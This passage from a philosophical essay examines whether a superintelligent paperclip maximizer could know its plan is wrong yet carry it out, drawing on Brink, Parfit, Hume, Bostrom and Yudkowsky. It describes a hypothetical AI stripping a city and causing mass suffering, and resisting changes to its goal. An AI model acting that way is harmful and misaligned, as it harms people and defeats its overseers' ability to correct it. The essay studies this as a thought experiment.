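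This may be all that the maximizer is doing when it discusses ethics with its victims. The case is less clear if it works alone on a moral question and concludes that nearly everyone has been mistaken about, say, the treatment of fish. It isn't trying to impress anyone, and it can't be reporting prevailing standards, because it has just rejected them.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defended internalism by comparing moral judgements to color judgements. He described a woman, blind from birth, with a machine that lets her feel through her skin which surfaces reflect which kinds of light. She calls ripe tomatoes red and grass green, and she is never wrong. Some philosophers deny that she really judges tomatoes to be red, because they think nobody has fully mastered color words without being able to have the right visual experiences. Others disagree. Smith argued that her reliability can't settle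 the dispute, since both sides accept it. In the same way, an amoralist's accurate use of "wrong" can't show that she is making moral judgements. Smith thought the amoralist tries to make them and fails.

The comparison shows that fluency is not decisive, but not that motivation matters to moral words in the way that sight may matter to color words. On one point it supports the other side. Blind people know without any machine that ripe tomatoes are red, because others have told them, but they don't know how red looks. By analogy, the amoralist would know that torture is wrong and lack only what usually comes with that knowledge.

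In 1994 Smith argued that philosophers who analyzed moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves used. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined. If so, perhaps only some people use "wrong" in a way that requires motivation.

### Whether externalists turn good people into fetishists

Smith also had a positive argument for internalism, which starts from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Smith is wondering whether to give to a famine appeal, and a friend persuades him that he should. The friend will expect him to give when the collector knocks. If he doesn't, there must be some special explanation, such as second thoughts or weakness of will. Faraci and McPherson add that if the friend had persuaded him only that giving was good etiquette, it would not be very surprising if he kept his money.

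An internalist can say that the motivation comes with the judgement. An externalist has to add a desire that would produce the right new motivation whichever way the conversation went. Smith argued that this could only be the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A good person's wish to feed the hungry would then derive from that desire. But good people care directly about the hungry, fairness and their own families. Smith called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about everything else only as a means to doing right.

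The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. David Copp pointed out that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her family. He added that a good person might simply be disposed to form a direct desire for whatever she comes to think right, without relying on a general desire to do what is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's view is closer to the one Smith attacked. She holds that a desire to be moral helps a good person get from judging that she ought to help someone to wanting to help, and that the new desire can later persist without the desire to be moral.

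Svavarsdóttir's account seems to fit how people change. It would be chilling if a man visited his sick wife only because it was right. But a farmer who has just been convinced by an argument that he ought to stop caging his hens may feel nothing for them yet. He may act on conscience alone for months before he starts to care how they are. That isn't fetishistic, and without a general concern to do right he might never have begun.

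Smith's evidence is that the motives of good and strong-willed people follow their judgements. This doesn't rule out other people, or machines, whose motives don't.

### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguished two things that "moral knowledge" can mean, knowing that something is wrong and understanding why it is wrong. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but begins to wonder whether there is something wrong with it. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a friend whose judgement she has good reason to trust, and the friend says it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well *know* that eating meat is wrong, just as she would know the way to the station if a reliable stranger told her, but she doesn't *understand why*.

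Hills thinks understanding why an act is right or wrong requires several abilities. Eleanor must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons for herself. She must also be able to do this in similar cases, but she can't yet say whether her friend's verdict extends to oysters. Hills uses this account to explain why relying on other people's word seems worse about morality than about train times. If Eleanor relies on her friend's authority, she can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

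Hills thus gives a version of Aristotle's beginner, who repeats the sentences of a science without understanding them. In her version, understanding can be tested without checking whether Eleanor gives up meat. But the maximizer could do very well on such tests. It could explain in detail why its plan is wrong and what would make a different plan slightly less wrong.

One reason to think understanding also needs feeling is that feelings direct attention. A nurse who winces when a doctor discusses a patient in front of his visitors may notice the patient's humiliation before she can explain what is wrong. People who never had such feelings would probably misjudge many new cases. But on this argument, feeling is a means of *acquiring* understanding, and an agent with enough predictive power might acquire it another way.

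Someone who explains why torture is wrong in the tone he would use for the offside rule may not have grasped how *much* it matters. But he might rank torture correctly against every other wrong and give the right reasons for the ranking. His coldness would still be a fault, though it would be hard to name anything he had failed to understand.

### Depression and conditional internalism

The main difficulty for this tradition is that people who are exhausted or ill can seem to keep their moral knowledge without being moved by it. Suppose a woman who has campaigned against famine for twenty years falls into a deep depression. She says she ought to send money to an appeal but feels no inclination to do it. It is hard to believe that she no longer knows what she knew last year, and she won't have to learn it again when she recovers. Ordinary weakness of will is less of a problem, because internalists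 require only *some* motivation, and a man who breaks his diet usually has some motivation to keep to it.

Faraci and McPherson discuss two ways to deal with the depressed campaigner. An internalist can insist that she is still motivated, but too faintly for her to notice. This is possible, but it is hard to see what could count against it. Alternatively, her judgement might still be the kind of state that moves people, but depression might keep it from moving her, just as careful packing keeps a fragile vase from breaking. As Faraci and McPherson point out, this second reply gives up strict internalism, because it allows her to make the judgement without being motivated.

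Many internalists therefore hold only the conditional view, which exempts people who are not psychologically normal or not practically rational. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, doubt that any such exemption will cover exactly the states that can break the link between judgement and motivation, such as apathy, addiction and compulsion. An internalist could exempt everyone in whom the link is broken, but that would make the view a tautology.

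Internalists often appeal to what ordinary speakers would say, so Strandberg and Björklund surveyed 176 people, nearly all of them students. In each of five stories, a woman called Anna watches a television program about a famine and is not motivated at all to give money. The participants said whether Anna could nevertheless think she was morally required to give.

| What the story adds about Anna | Could she think she is required to give? (% yes) |
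|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 |
| She is mentally healthy | 79 |
| She is deeply depressed | 79 |
| She is apathetic | 60 |
| She is a psychopath | 42 |

Most people said yes about both the healthy Anna and the depressed one, at the same rate. If conditional internalism matched ordinary usage, most should have said no about the healthy Anna and yes about the depressed one. A majority said no only about the psychopath. These are young students' opinions about how to describe a story, and they can't show what moral judgements are. Strandberg and Björklund also note that judgement and motivation could be very closely linked without that link being part of what moral words mean. But the results make it harder for internalists to claim that common sense is on their side.

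A still weaker view, *communal internalism*, requires only that a person who makes moral judgements belong to a society where such judgements generally come with motivation. On this view, both the depressed campaigner and a healthy cynic can make moral judgements. Oddly, whether the maximizer could make them would depend on which society it belonged to. Maximizers living on a planet where none of them was ever moved by morality would make no moral judgements, whatever words they used, but a single maximizer that counted as a member of human society could judge that its plan was wrong and still carry it out.

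## The view that moral facts can be known and disregarded

In everyday terms, a maximizer that judges its plan to be wrong and carries it out anyway knows the plan is wrong and doesn't care. Similarly, if a landlord leaves a tenant without heating in January and cheerfully agrees that he is treating her badly, few people would say that he hasn't learned what "badly" means. Some moral realists think the everyday description is literally true. On their view, a clever enough agent can learn the moral facts, and what it does next depends on what it wants.

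### Brink's amoralist

In the 1980s the philosopher David Brink argued for this view using the example of the amoralist. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), which takes Brink's side, quotes his description of a person who "regards certain demands as moral demands", and not just as conventions, but remains unmoved. The description doesn't seem contradictory, and if such a person is possible, strict internalism is false.

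Internalists usually reply that the amoralist is only using moral words in inverted commas, and Brink complains that this fails to take her seriously. The amoralist asks why she should care about doing what is right. The internalist tells her that if she has to ask, she isn't really talking about what is right, which dismisses her question without giving her any reason to care.

*The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* argues that "Why should I do what I should do?" makes sense, though it appears to answer itself, because "should" has two senses here. The amoralist already accepts that she *morally* should keep her promise. She wants to know whether she has any reason to do what she morally should, and she can't learn that from the meaning of the word "moral".

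Brink also thought that amoralists had a long history in philosophy, and cited Thrasymachus, who argues in Plato's *Republic* that injustice pays. Klassen, in *The Case for Externalism in Moral Theory*, objects that Thrasymachus is a poor example. Thrasymachus says that what people call justice is really a vice because it doesn't pay, which assumes that a genuine virtue would give people reasons to act. An amoralist would instead agree that justice is a virtue and ask why he should care. Klassen is probably right about Thrasymachus, but Brink's argument requires only that an amoralist be possible.

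Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, denies that Brink has described a possible amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements without being moved by them. If moral judgement includes motivation, such a person is no more conceivable than a married bachelor, so Brink can't simply announce that he has conceived of one. Lenman imagines a planet called Amorality, where universities have morality departments. Their scientists detect moral facts far better than humans do and record them carefully, but nobody there ever wants or does anything differently as a result. Lenman finds this story preposterous, and thinks it shouldn't be if externalism is true. He concludes that an amoralist can talk about morality only because she lives among people who care about it.

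A communal internalist would agree that nobody on this planet makes moral judgements, but it doesn't follow that everyone who makes moral judgements must care. Similarly, promising wouldn't exist if nobody had ever kept a promise, but a swindler among honest people still makes promises, even though he breaks them.

### Patrick and Virginia

Svavarsdóttir gives the example of an indifferent man, Patrick. As Wallace (2001) summarizes it, Patrick appears to be good at moral thinking and accepts moral conclusions, but shows no tendency to care whether he acts on them. The example doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is conceivable, because Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's behavior as something to investigate. He may be lying, have a moral motive too weak ever to show, or be using moral words in inverted commas. Or he may understand those words perfectly well and lack the desire to be moral.

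Svavarsdóttir finds the last explanation the most plausible. If Patrick were missing a moral concept, we would expect him to make mistakes, such as calling a fair trial unjust or failing to see that a principle he accepts condemns a friend. But his judgements are fine, and only his motives are unusual. Her main argument is about the burden of proof. Anyone who rules out an explanation in advance needs a good reason. Internalists have to rule out the missing-desire explanation as incoherent, and she argues that they can't justify this without assuming internalism.

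The philosopher Robert Johnson replied by considering Patrick's morally committed acquaintance Virginia. Johnson thinks she would respond to Patrick's indifference by describing the injustice again in detail, as if he hadn't yet accepted that it was one. This would suggest that people can't really conceive of someone accepting a moral judgement and not caring. Svavarsdóttir (2001) answers that many people would give up on Patrick. Those who kept talking might be hoping that some detail would move him. Charities do something similar when they send photographs of a hungry child to donors who already know that children are hungry.

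She doesn't explain every failure of motivation by a missing desire. She thinks a severely depressed person differs from Virginia in some other way, and perhaps a tired person does too. But healthy people can lose motivation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aid worker who decides she has done enough and loses her motivation to help, while still judging that she ought to.

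### Moral facts as natural facts

Patrick's case leaves open what he knows when he knows that something is wrong. Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton are naturalists, who think that moral facts are natural facts, of the same general kind as the facts scientists study. According to the review *Brink's Moral Realism*, Brink holds that natural properties constitute moral ones, much as lost jobs and unsold goods might constitute a recession even if no list of such things would define the word. He doesn't claim that anyone could define moral words in scientific terms.

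Brink's account also makes moral knowledge fairly ordinary. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he holds that people discover moral facts by studying human flourishing with the normal tools of the social sciences. If epidemiologists find that a factory's smoke is giving local children asthma, they have learned much of what makes it wrong to keep the factory running.

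If wrongness consists in something like needless damage to human flourishing, an agent that can forecast exactly how its plan will starve people already has most of the evidence it needs to judge the plan wrong. A paperclip maximizer can work out that its plan is about as wrong as a plan can be and still go on making paperclips. Naturalism therefore supports the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral facts, but it doesn't guarantee that learning them would motivate the agent to act on them.

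Naturalists point to human psychology to explain why moral facts move most people. Brink suggests that if sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume believed, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what morality requires. Railton adds that people generally want to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint. He also thinks that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that acting morally serves their existing ends. The maximizer has no sympathy and no wish to justify itself, so on this view more evidence about human suffering gives it no motive to act morally.

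Lenman argues that an agent like this has only found something that *accompanies* goodness. He imagines that the scientists of Amorality, who don't eat, discover a chemical property that belongs to all and only delicious foods. Human chefs would welcome the discovery, but Lenman denies that the scientists have been investigating deliciousness, because they lack the concept and can't know that the foods are delicious. Similarly, a complete file on human flourishing might not contain the thought that destroying human flourishing is wrong. A naturalist can reply that the scientists have found the property chefs care about and lack only the chefs' way of thinking about it.

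It is also hard to explain how moral words come to refer to natural properties. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) discusses attempts to model them on names, which pass from speaker to speaker, with each speaker intending to refer to whatever the previous one did. It criticizes this approach for making moral disagreement hard to explain. Suppose a society of maximizers had always used "wrong" for whatever wastes wire. If their word refers to wasting wire, then when they deny that their plan is wrong, they aren't contradicting a human who says it is, although they seem to be. Brink proposed instead that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify their characters, actions and institutions to one another.

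Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, objects more generally that Brink's theory can't explain the normativity of moral judgement. Even if the maximizer knows all the facts that make its plan wrong, it may not see that they count against the plan. Not every externalist realist is a naturalist like Brink. According to Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends an "anti-reductive" version of externalist realism in a 2025 book. But anyone who separates moral knowledge from motivation has to say whether an unmoved agent is failing in some way or just has different tastes.

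Wallace accepts that people like Patrick are possible, but objects that on Svavarsdóttir's account the desire to be moral is optional, like a taste for clams. He thinks that people who are moved by an act's wrongness are responding to it correctly. Svavarsdóttir replies that her account allows for this. Someone who believes that it's raining, and that the match is off if it's raining, ought to conclude that the match is off, even though whether she does is only a fact about her psychology. Similarly, reason might require people to have a desire that some of them lack.

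### Reasons that don't depend on desires

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that a desire can be irrational because it gives its owner no reason to act. Hume had held that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or some other error in reasoning about facts. Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. When a woman helps a stranger, her reason is usually that the stranger needs help, not that she wants to help.

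Parfit is mainly arguing here against the theory that people have most reason to do what would best achieve what they *would* want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. He imagines that he knows everything and thinks clearly but still prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. If he owned a Doomsday Machine, the theory would imply that it was rational for him to use it.

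A defender of the theory could say that nobody with such a preference is thinking clearly. Parfit points out that the defender could make this true by definition, but would then have to decide which desires are irrational before deciding who counts as thinking clearly, which would concede the objection.

Parfit later gave a shorter argument about agony. As T. R. Edward sets it out, it concerns a man who doesn't care about his own future agony. The first premise is that he still has a reason to avoid it. If people had reason only to satisfy their present desires, he would have no such reason, so that theory of reasons must be false. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. Most people will find it hard to deny, but a Humean can deny it without contradiction.

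On this approach, the maximizer may know everything about suffering. Its victims' agony gives it a reason to stop, and it is irrational not to respond to that reason. However, Parfit doesn't think that every strange desire is irrational. He calls the desire of a man in Thomas Nagel's example, who wants there to be parsley on the moon, "an excellent whim". A wish for more paperclips might not be irrational either. Parfit thinks the charge of irrationality is more plausible when it concerns people's preferences about possible pains and pleasures.

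### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

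Someone might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to toughen himself, but this man prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit says that this is no reason at all. The man has made no factual mistake, so if Parfit is right, a fully informed person can still be irrational.

The philosopher Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper subtitled *Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters*. She thinks the man seems irrational mainly because Parfit has told us so little about him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which criticizes her argument, describes two ways she fills in the story.

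In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the operation and does what he can to make sure it happens, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to escape it. It is almost as if someone else takes over his body once a week, so his actions on Monday look less like imprudence and more like mistreating another person.

In the other version, his indifference lasts all through Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that an odd evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle of detachment. On Tuesdays he feels pain but stays calm, like a monk walking over hot coals. Once we picture him in detail, he seems peculiar but quite sensible, because he schedules his operations for Tuesdays, when they will bother him least.

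*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. He cares about how pain affects him, which only happens to depend on the day of the week. To separate the two, we can offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would convince him that it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself, and then make him suffer intensely. The Wednesday session would make him suffer only moderately. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems so sensible.

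This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, who by stipulation cares about his pain on Tuesdays. Street's version with the midnight change is closer to Parfit's text, but it doesn't clearly excuse the man either, since we still call a drinker foolish even though he and his hungover self want different things.

Someone who chooses the machine on Tuesday can have consistent preferences and no false beliefs about pain. One can object that he still seems irrational, but a Humean can reply that he seems that way because hardly anyone shares his preferences. So a person can have complete information about pain without being concerned about it. Whether the man is making a mistake depends on whether there are reasons that don't come from what he wants.

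Even if Parfit is right about this man, the maximizer's case is different, because the man ignores his *own* pain. Parfit also describes someone who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about people a few steps further away. He calls this pattern of concern irrational because the line is arbitrary. But he says that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". The maximizer draws no arbitrary line between people, since it cares about none of them. To show that it is irrational, Parfit would need the stronger claim that reason requires everyone to care about the needs of others. He describes that claim in *Reasons and Persons* and deliberately leaves it open.

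### Would more intelligence help?

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which covers more than bad reasoning. Intelligence can help people detect some irrational preferences. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each exchange until he had his original drink back and less money. If he were cleverer, he would probably notice. But the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could become cleverer and just get better at moving his operations to Tuesdays, which is why Bostrom allows that he might be irrational without being unintelligent.

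Wallace would reserve "irrational" for people who fail to live up to their own judgements about what they have reason to do. A woman in mid-career who doesn't believe she has any reason to save for retirement is imprudent, but she isn't irrational in his sense. She would be irrational if she agreed that she had a strong reason to save and still felt no motivation to do it.

If the maximizer agrees that human agony counts heavily against its plan but is not moved, it is irrational by Wallace's standard. It has already reached the right conclusion, though, so a better argument for that conclusion would correct nothing. Suppose instead that it knows the plan is wrong but denies that this gives it any reason to stop. If Parfit is right about reasons, and reason does require concern for others, then the maximizer is ignorant of a truth about reasons, though not of what its victims will suffer.

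It is harder to say whether greater intelligence would reveal that truth. People usually find their mistakes when a prediction fails or two of their beliefs conflict, but the maximizer's predictions are correct and its beliefs may be consistent. It would have to recognize that agony counts against the plan just by thinking about agony. Parfit considered the hope that people who knew the facts and thought clearly would lose their irrational desires, but wrote that this is "hard to predict".

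## The view that the indifferent agent only has different values

Parfit thinks the agony of the maximizer's victims gives it a reason to stop, whatever it wants. Followers of Hume deny that there are reasons of this kind. On their view, the maximizer could know everything about suffering and reason flawlessly, and still have no reason to change its plan. People would have good grounds to fear and fight it, but they couldn't correct it, because it would have made no mistake.

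### Reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought that reason works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without some such purpose he would not care about the total. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move a man who is indifferent to both. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" (emotions and desires) because he thought it could only direct motives that a person already has.

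Hume also argued that a passion cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. He thought his anger no more referred to something else than his height did. On his view, we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. But Hume thought that a man who made no such error could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Parfit later used the same preference to argue for the opposite conclusion.

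Hume overstated his case, since people are usually angry *with* someone *about* something. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the overstatement. A wish for more paperclips represents a world with more paperclips in it, but unlike a belief that the world is full of paperclips, the wish isn't false if there are only a few.

Hume could also explain why indifference to others looks like a failure of reason. He counted benevolence and kindness to children as passions, but thought they are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, a woman who thinks she is helping a stranger from reason alone may be acting on a calm desire that the maximizer doesn't have.

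Hume may not have kept to his own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he seems to say elsewhere that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause motives. A man who learns that the dentist will hurt him may start to dread the visit without any further desire. That would be a problem for the claim that beliefs never produce motives in human beings, but it wouldn't show that a belief about someone else's pain must move a mind that has never felt pain.

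### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom drew on Hume to defend the orthogonality thesis but did not want to depend on him. The thesis is that instrumental intelligence can go with "more or less" any final goal, which leaves room for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

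The Humean theory of motivation would protect the thesis from the objection that great intelligence brings certain beliefs, which in turn bring motives. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. If believing a plan to be wrong always creates some motivation against it, the agent's desire for paperclips might still be stronger. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it reliably steers the world toward some goal. Finally, even if nobody could fully comprehend a moral fact without being moved by it, comprehending it might take a faculty that planning doesn't require.

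These replies defend the thesis, but some do so by granting that the agent lacks something. A maximizer without the motivating beliefs is ignorant, and one without the extra faculty can't fully comprehend morality. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with all four answers about what is wrong with the maximizer. Bostrom wanted to show that such an agent is possible and would be dangerous, which did not require him to decide whether it was making a mistake.

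Bostrom thinks that even a very intelligent agent that examined its goal would usually have a reason to keep it. The maximizer judges any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it came to care about people. An agent might still adopt a new goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already wanted to become compassionate. But the maximizer doesn't want to become compassionate, and it would change its goal to win trust only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

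*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to use. Armstrong observes that a person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, though the gun doesn't change his intelligence. People already use their full intelligence on tasks they don't value for their own sake, from solving equations to putting sharks into tanks. He sees no reason why a machine could not pursue the same things for their own sake.

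### How the paperclip maximizer chooses

Yudkowsky argues for the possibility of such an agent by describing how to build one. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. In his 2013 exchange with Pearce, he explained how it would work, in three steps:

1. It builds a model of the world. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, favoring simpler ones, and as evidence comes in it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the evidence best.
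2. It uses the model to calculate how many paperclips it should expect from each action open to it.
3. It takes the action with the highest number.

As a formula, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*w* | *a*, *e*) × N(*w*)

Here *e* is the agent's evidence and *w* is one way the future might go. P(*w* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of that future if the agent takes action *a*, and N(*w*) is the number of paperclips in it. The agent multiplies the two for each possible future and adds up the results.

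Suppose that the maximizer can either strip a city for its steel or mine iron in an empty desert, and that it correctly makes these (invented) forecasts:

| Action | What happens | Probability | Paperclips | People who suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the city | Nobody stops it | 0.9 | 10 billion | 2 million |
| Strip the city | The army stops it partway | 0.1 | 1 billion | 200,000 |
| Mine the desert | The mine works as planned | 1 | 8 billion | 0 |

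The expected number of paperclips from the city is 0.9 × 10 billion + 0.1 × 1 billion, or 9.1 billion. The desert would yield 8 billion, so the maximizer strips the city.

The maximizer has not overlooked the last column. It had to foresee the panic to estimate the army's chances, and it can calculate the expected number of victims, 1.82 million. But N counts only paperclips. If every victim suffered ten times as much and the other columns stayed the same, the maximizer would update its forecast of the suffering and make the same choice.

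A second agent could have exactly the same model of the world but subtract 1,000 paperclips from its total for each person who suffers. It would value the city at 9.1 billion minus 1.82 billion, or 7.28 billion paperclips, so it would mine the desert. The two agents would give the same answer to any question about what the victims will go through, and they would choose differently only because the second counts suffering against its total.

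Nothing in this design feels pleasure or pain, whereas Pearce had pictured the maximizer as a fanatic who finds paperclips thrilling. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks the agent is impossible has to deny that a superintelligence could accurately work out how many paperclips each action would produce. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, supports this with a thought experiment. People who were paid enough for each paperclip would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same problem, and wanting them wouldn't make it harder.

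### Knowing about pain without feeling its pull

Pearce answers that the maximizer doesn't know what its victims' agony is like. Yudkowsky replies that learning about the world means narrowing down the ways it might be, and the maximizer can rule out every false hypothesis about a victim. It can predict what her nerves will do, how desperately she will want the pain to stop, and even how she would later write that it was impossible to describe. Nothing she does will surprise it, so Yudkowsky thinks it has nothing left to understand. He grants that someone could define "knowing" agony to require experiencing it, but he considers that definition somewhat arbitrary. It would also make humans ignorant of the appeal of paperclips, as in the parody of Pearce's argument.

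Yudkowsky also has an explanation of why this seems wrong to Pearce. When a woman burns her hand, her brain generates something like an instruction to make the feeling stop. She can't tell by introspection that it is an instruction, or how it works, so the awfulness seems to be part of the pain itself. If she then tries to imagine another mind that fully understands her pain, she uses her own brain to do it. The pain she imagines still comes with the instruction, so she imagines a mind that wants the pain to stop. The maximizer would be more like a programmer who reads a command to delete every file on a computer and understands exactly what it does without running it.

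Pearce's example of heroin is a problem for this explanation, and Yudkowsky was less sure how to answer it. He suggested that the bliss at least makes people want heroin again later, and that a being incapable of any desire would also be incapable of happiness. If he was wrong, what a feeling is like is less closely tied to what it makes people want than his explanation implies.

If the explanation is right, pain would seem to compel every mind even if it didn't. This removes one reason to believe Pearce, but it doesn't prove that forecasts include everything there is to know. Anyone who thinks Mary learned something when she first saw red will probably think the maximizer has something to learn about agony. The maximizer's design allows for this, because even if its model of a victim were so detailed that the model itself suffered, the suffering would not change what N counts.

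### Moral truths that other minds need not care about

Yudkowsky is a cognitivist who thinks that some moral judgements are true, not just matters of taste. In his view, when people call something right or wrong, they are comparing it with a particular standard that gives weight to things like happiness. Whether stripping the city meets that standard depends on the physical facts and on what follows logically from the standard. Stripping the city plainly doesn't meet it, so it is true that doing so is wrong.

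The maximizer can also work out that its plan is wrong, just as people can work out that sparing the city would waste steel. The two sides need not disagree about anything, any more than a librarian who shelves books by author disagrees with one who shelves them by height. The maximizer ranks actions by the number of paperclips they produce. It doesn't claim that paperclips are *morally* better than people, and moral rankings don't affect what it does.

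Yudkowsky says he isn't a moral realist, but by "moral realism" he means the view that some facts would compel any mind that knew them. Others in the same discussion pointed out that many philosophers use the term more broadly, and he might count as a realist in their sense. He doesn't think torture would become right if people came to approve of it.

Yudkowsky's maximizer is therefore like Brink's amoralist in that it can know the moral facts and disregard them. Unlike Parfit, Yudkowsky doesn't think it is failing to respond to a reason. One might object that he has given no grounds for preferring the human standard except that it is ours. He can answer that happiness really is better than paperclips, and that "better" already refers to the human standard. This answer is consistent, and it lets people condemn the maximizer without embarrassment, but it doesn't show that the maximizer falls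 short of a standard it has reason to accept.

### Views on which there is nothing to know

Mackie thought people who make moral judgements claim more than this. In his 1977 book *Ethics*, he argued that to call an act wrong is to say it has a feature that gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they want. He thought such a feature would be very strange. The height of a cliff keeps a walker back from the edge only if she wants to live, but the wrongness of pushing her off would have to influence anyone who recognized it. People would also need some special way to detect this wrongness, and it is hard to see how it would be connected to ordinary facts. We say that hurting a child for fun is wrong *because* it is cruel, but Mackie asked what in the world this "because" refers to.

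He concluded that nothing has such features and that people mistake their own attitudes for something outside them. If he is right, a maximizer that finds nothing objectively wrong with its plan is better informed on this point than victims who believe the plan is objectively wrong.

The argument works best against moral facts that would motivate anyone who knew them. Someone could know Brink's facts about human flourishing without being motivated by them, so those facts needn't be strange. Mackie would say that they are not what people mean by wrongness. He thought that a defender of objective values should look for other things that are just as puzzling, such as numbers, which we can't observe either. If mathematicians can know about numbers, strangeness alone doesn't rule out moral facts.

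*Expressivists* think that Mackie misread what people do when they make moral judgements. On their view, "that's wrong" expresses disapproval or a similar attitude rather than describing a feature of the act. Many readers have found an early form of this view in Hume, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy urges caution, because Hume never said that judgements must come from reason alone to be beliefs. An expressivist can say that the maximizer perfectly predicts when people will call something wrong but never itself judges anything wrong, because it has no disapproval to express.

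Expressivists can deny that agony is bad only because people disapprove of it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that when someone says torture would be wrong even if everyone liked it, they are expressing disapproval of torture in that case too. Expressivists have more trouble with sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong". A person can accept this sentence without disapproving of lying, so "wrong" seems to contribute something besides an attitude.

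### Evolution and the badness of pain

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that even if there are moral facts, realists can't explain how people would have come to know them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to go closer would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have a primitive version of the second idea, since they treat past grooming or food sharing as a reason to help in return. Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation demands some response, rather than moral judgements themselves, and that these tendencies influence the judgements they later make.

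Realists then have to say whether this influence had anything to do with the moral facts. If it didn't, our values could match those facts only by extraordinary luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda with only the wind and tides to steer it. The alternative is that evolution favored ancestors who could grasp moral facts. But a mother who believes that she should feed her children will raise more of them whether or not the belief is true, so its truth doesn't help explain why the belief spread. Street concludes that there are no values independent of our evaluative attitudes. If an agent's reasons depend on its own attitudes, then an agent that values only paperclips has no reason to spare anyone.

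Pain may be an exception. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues that evolution led our ancestors to avoid harmful things mostly by making those things painful. If pain is usually bad for whoever feels it, the beliefs that evolution produced this way, such as that it is bad to starve or break a leg, are mostly true. Our ancestors needed no insight into moral facts to form these beliefs, because evolution produced the pain and the belief together. If pain usually isn't bad, most of what people value is probably mistaken, which Skarsaune thinks realists can accept.

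Street anticipated an appeal to pain. She objects that realists have to treat values as independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including the aversion that makes a sensation painful. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Nagel and Parfit claim only that the badness of agony is independent of what people *believe* about it, so it can still depend on how much the sufferer minds.

That seems a fair description of their view, but Skarsaune's argument assumes that pain is bad. Carlsmith, who denies that we have special access to the badness of pain, could still ask how anyone knows this. The argument is also only about pain being bad *for the sufferer*, which Skarsaune distinguishes from the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent it. The maximizer could agree that agony is bad for the people in the city, and that they have every reason to run, without accepting that it has any reason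 to leave them alone.

### Whether the design assumes what it is meant to prove

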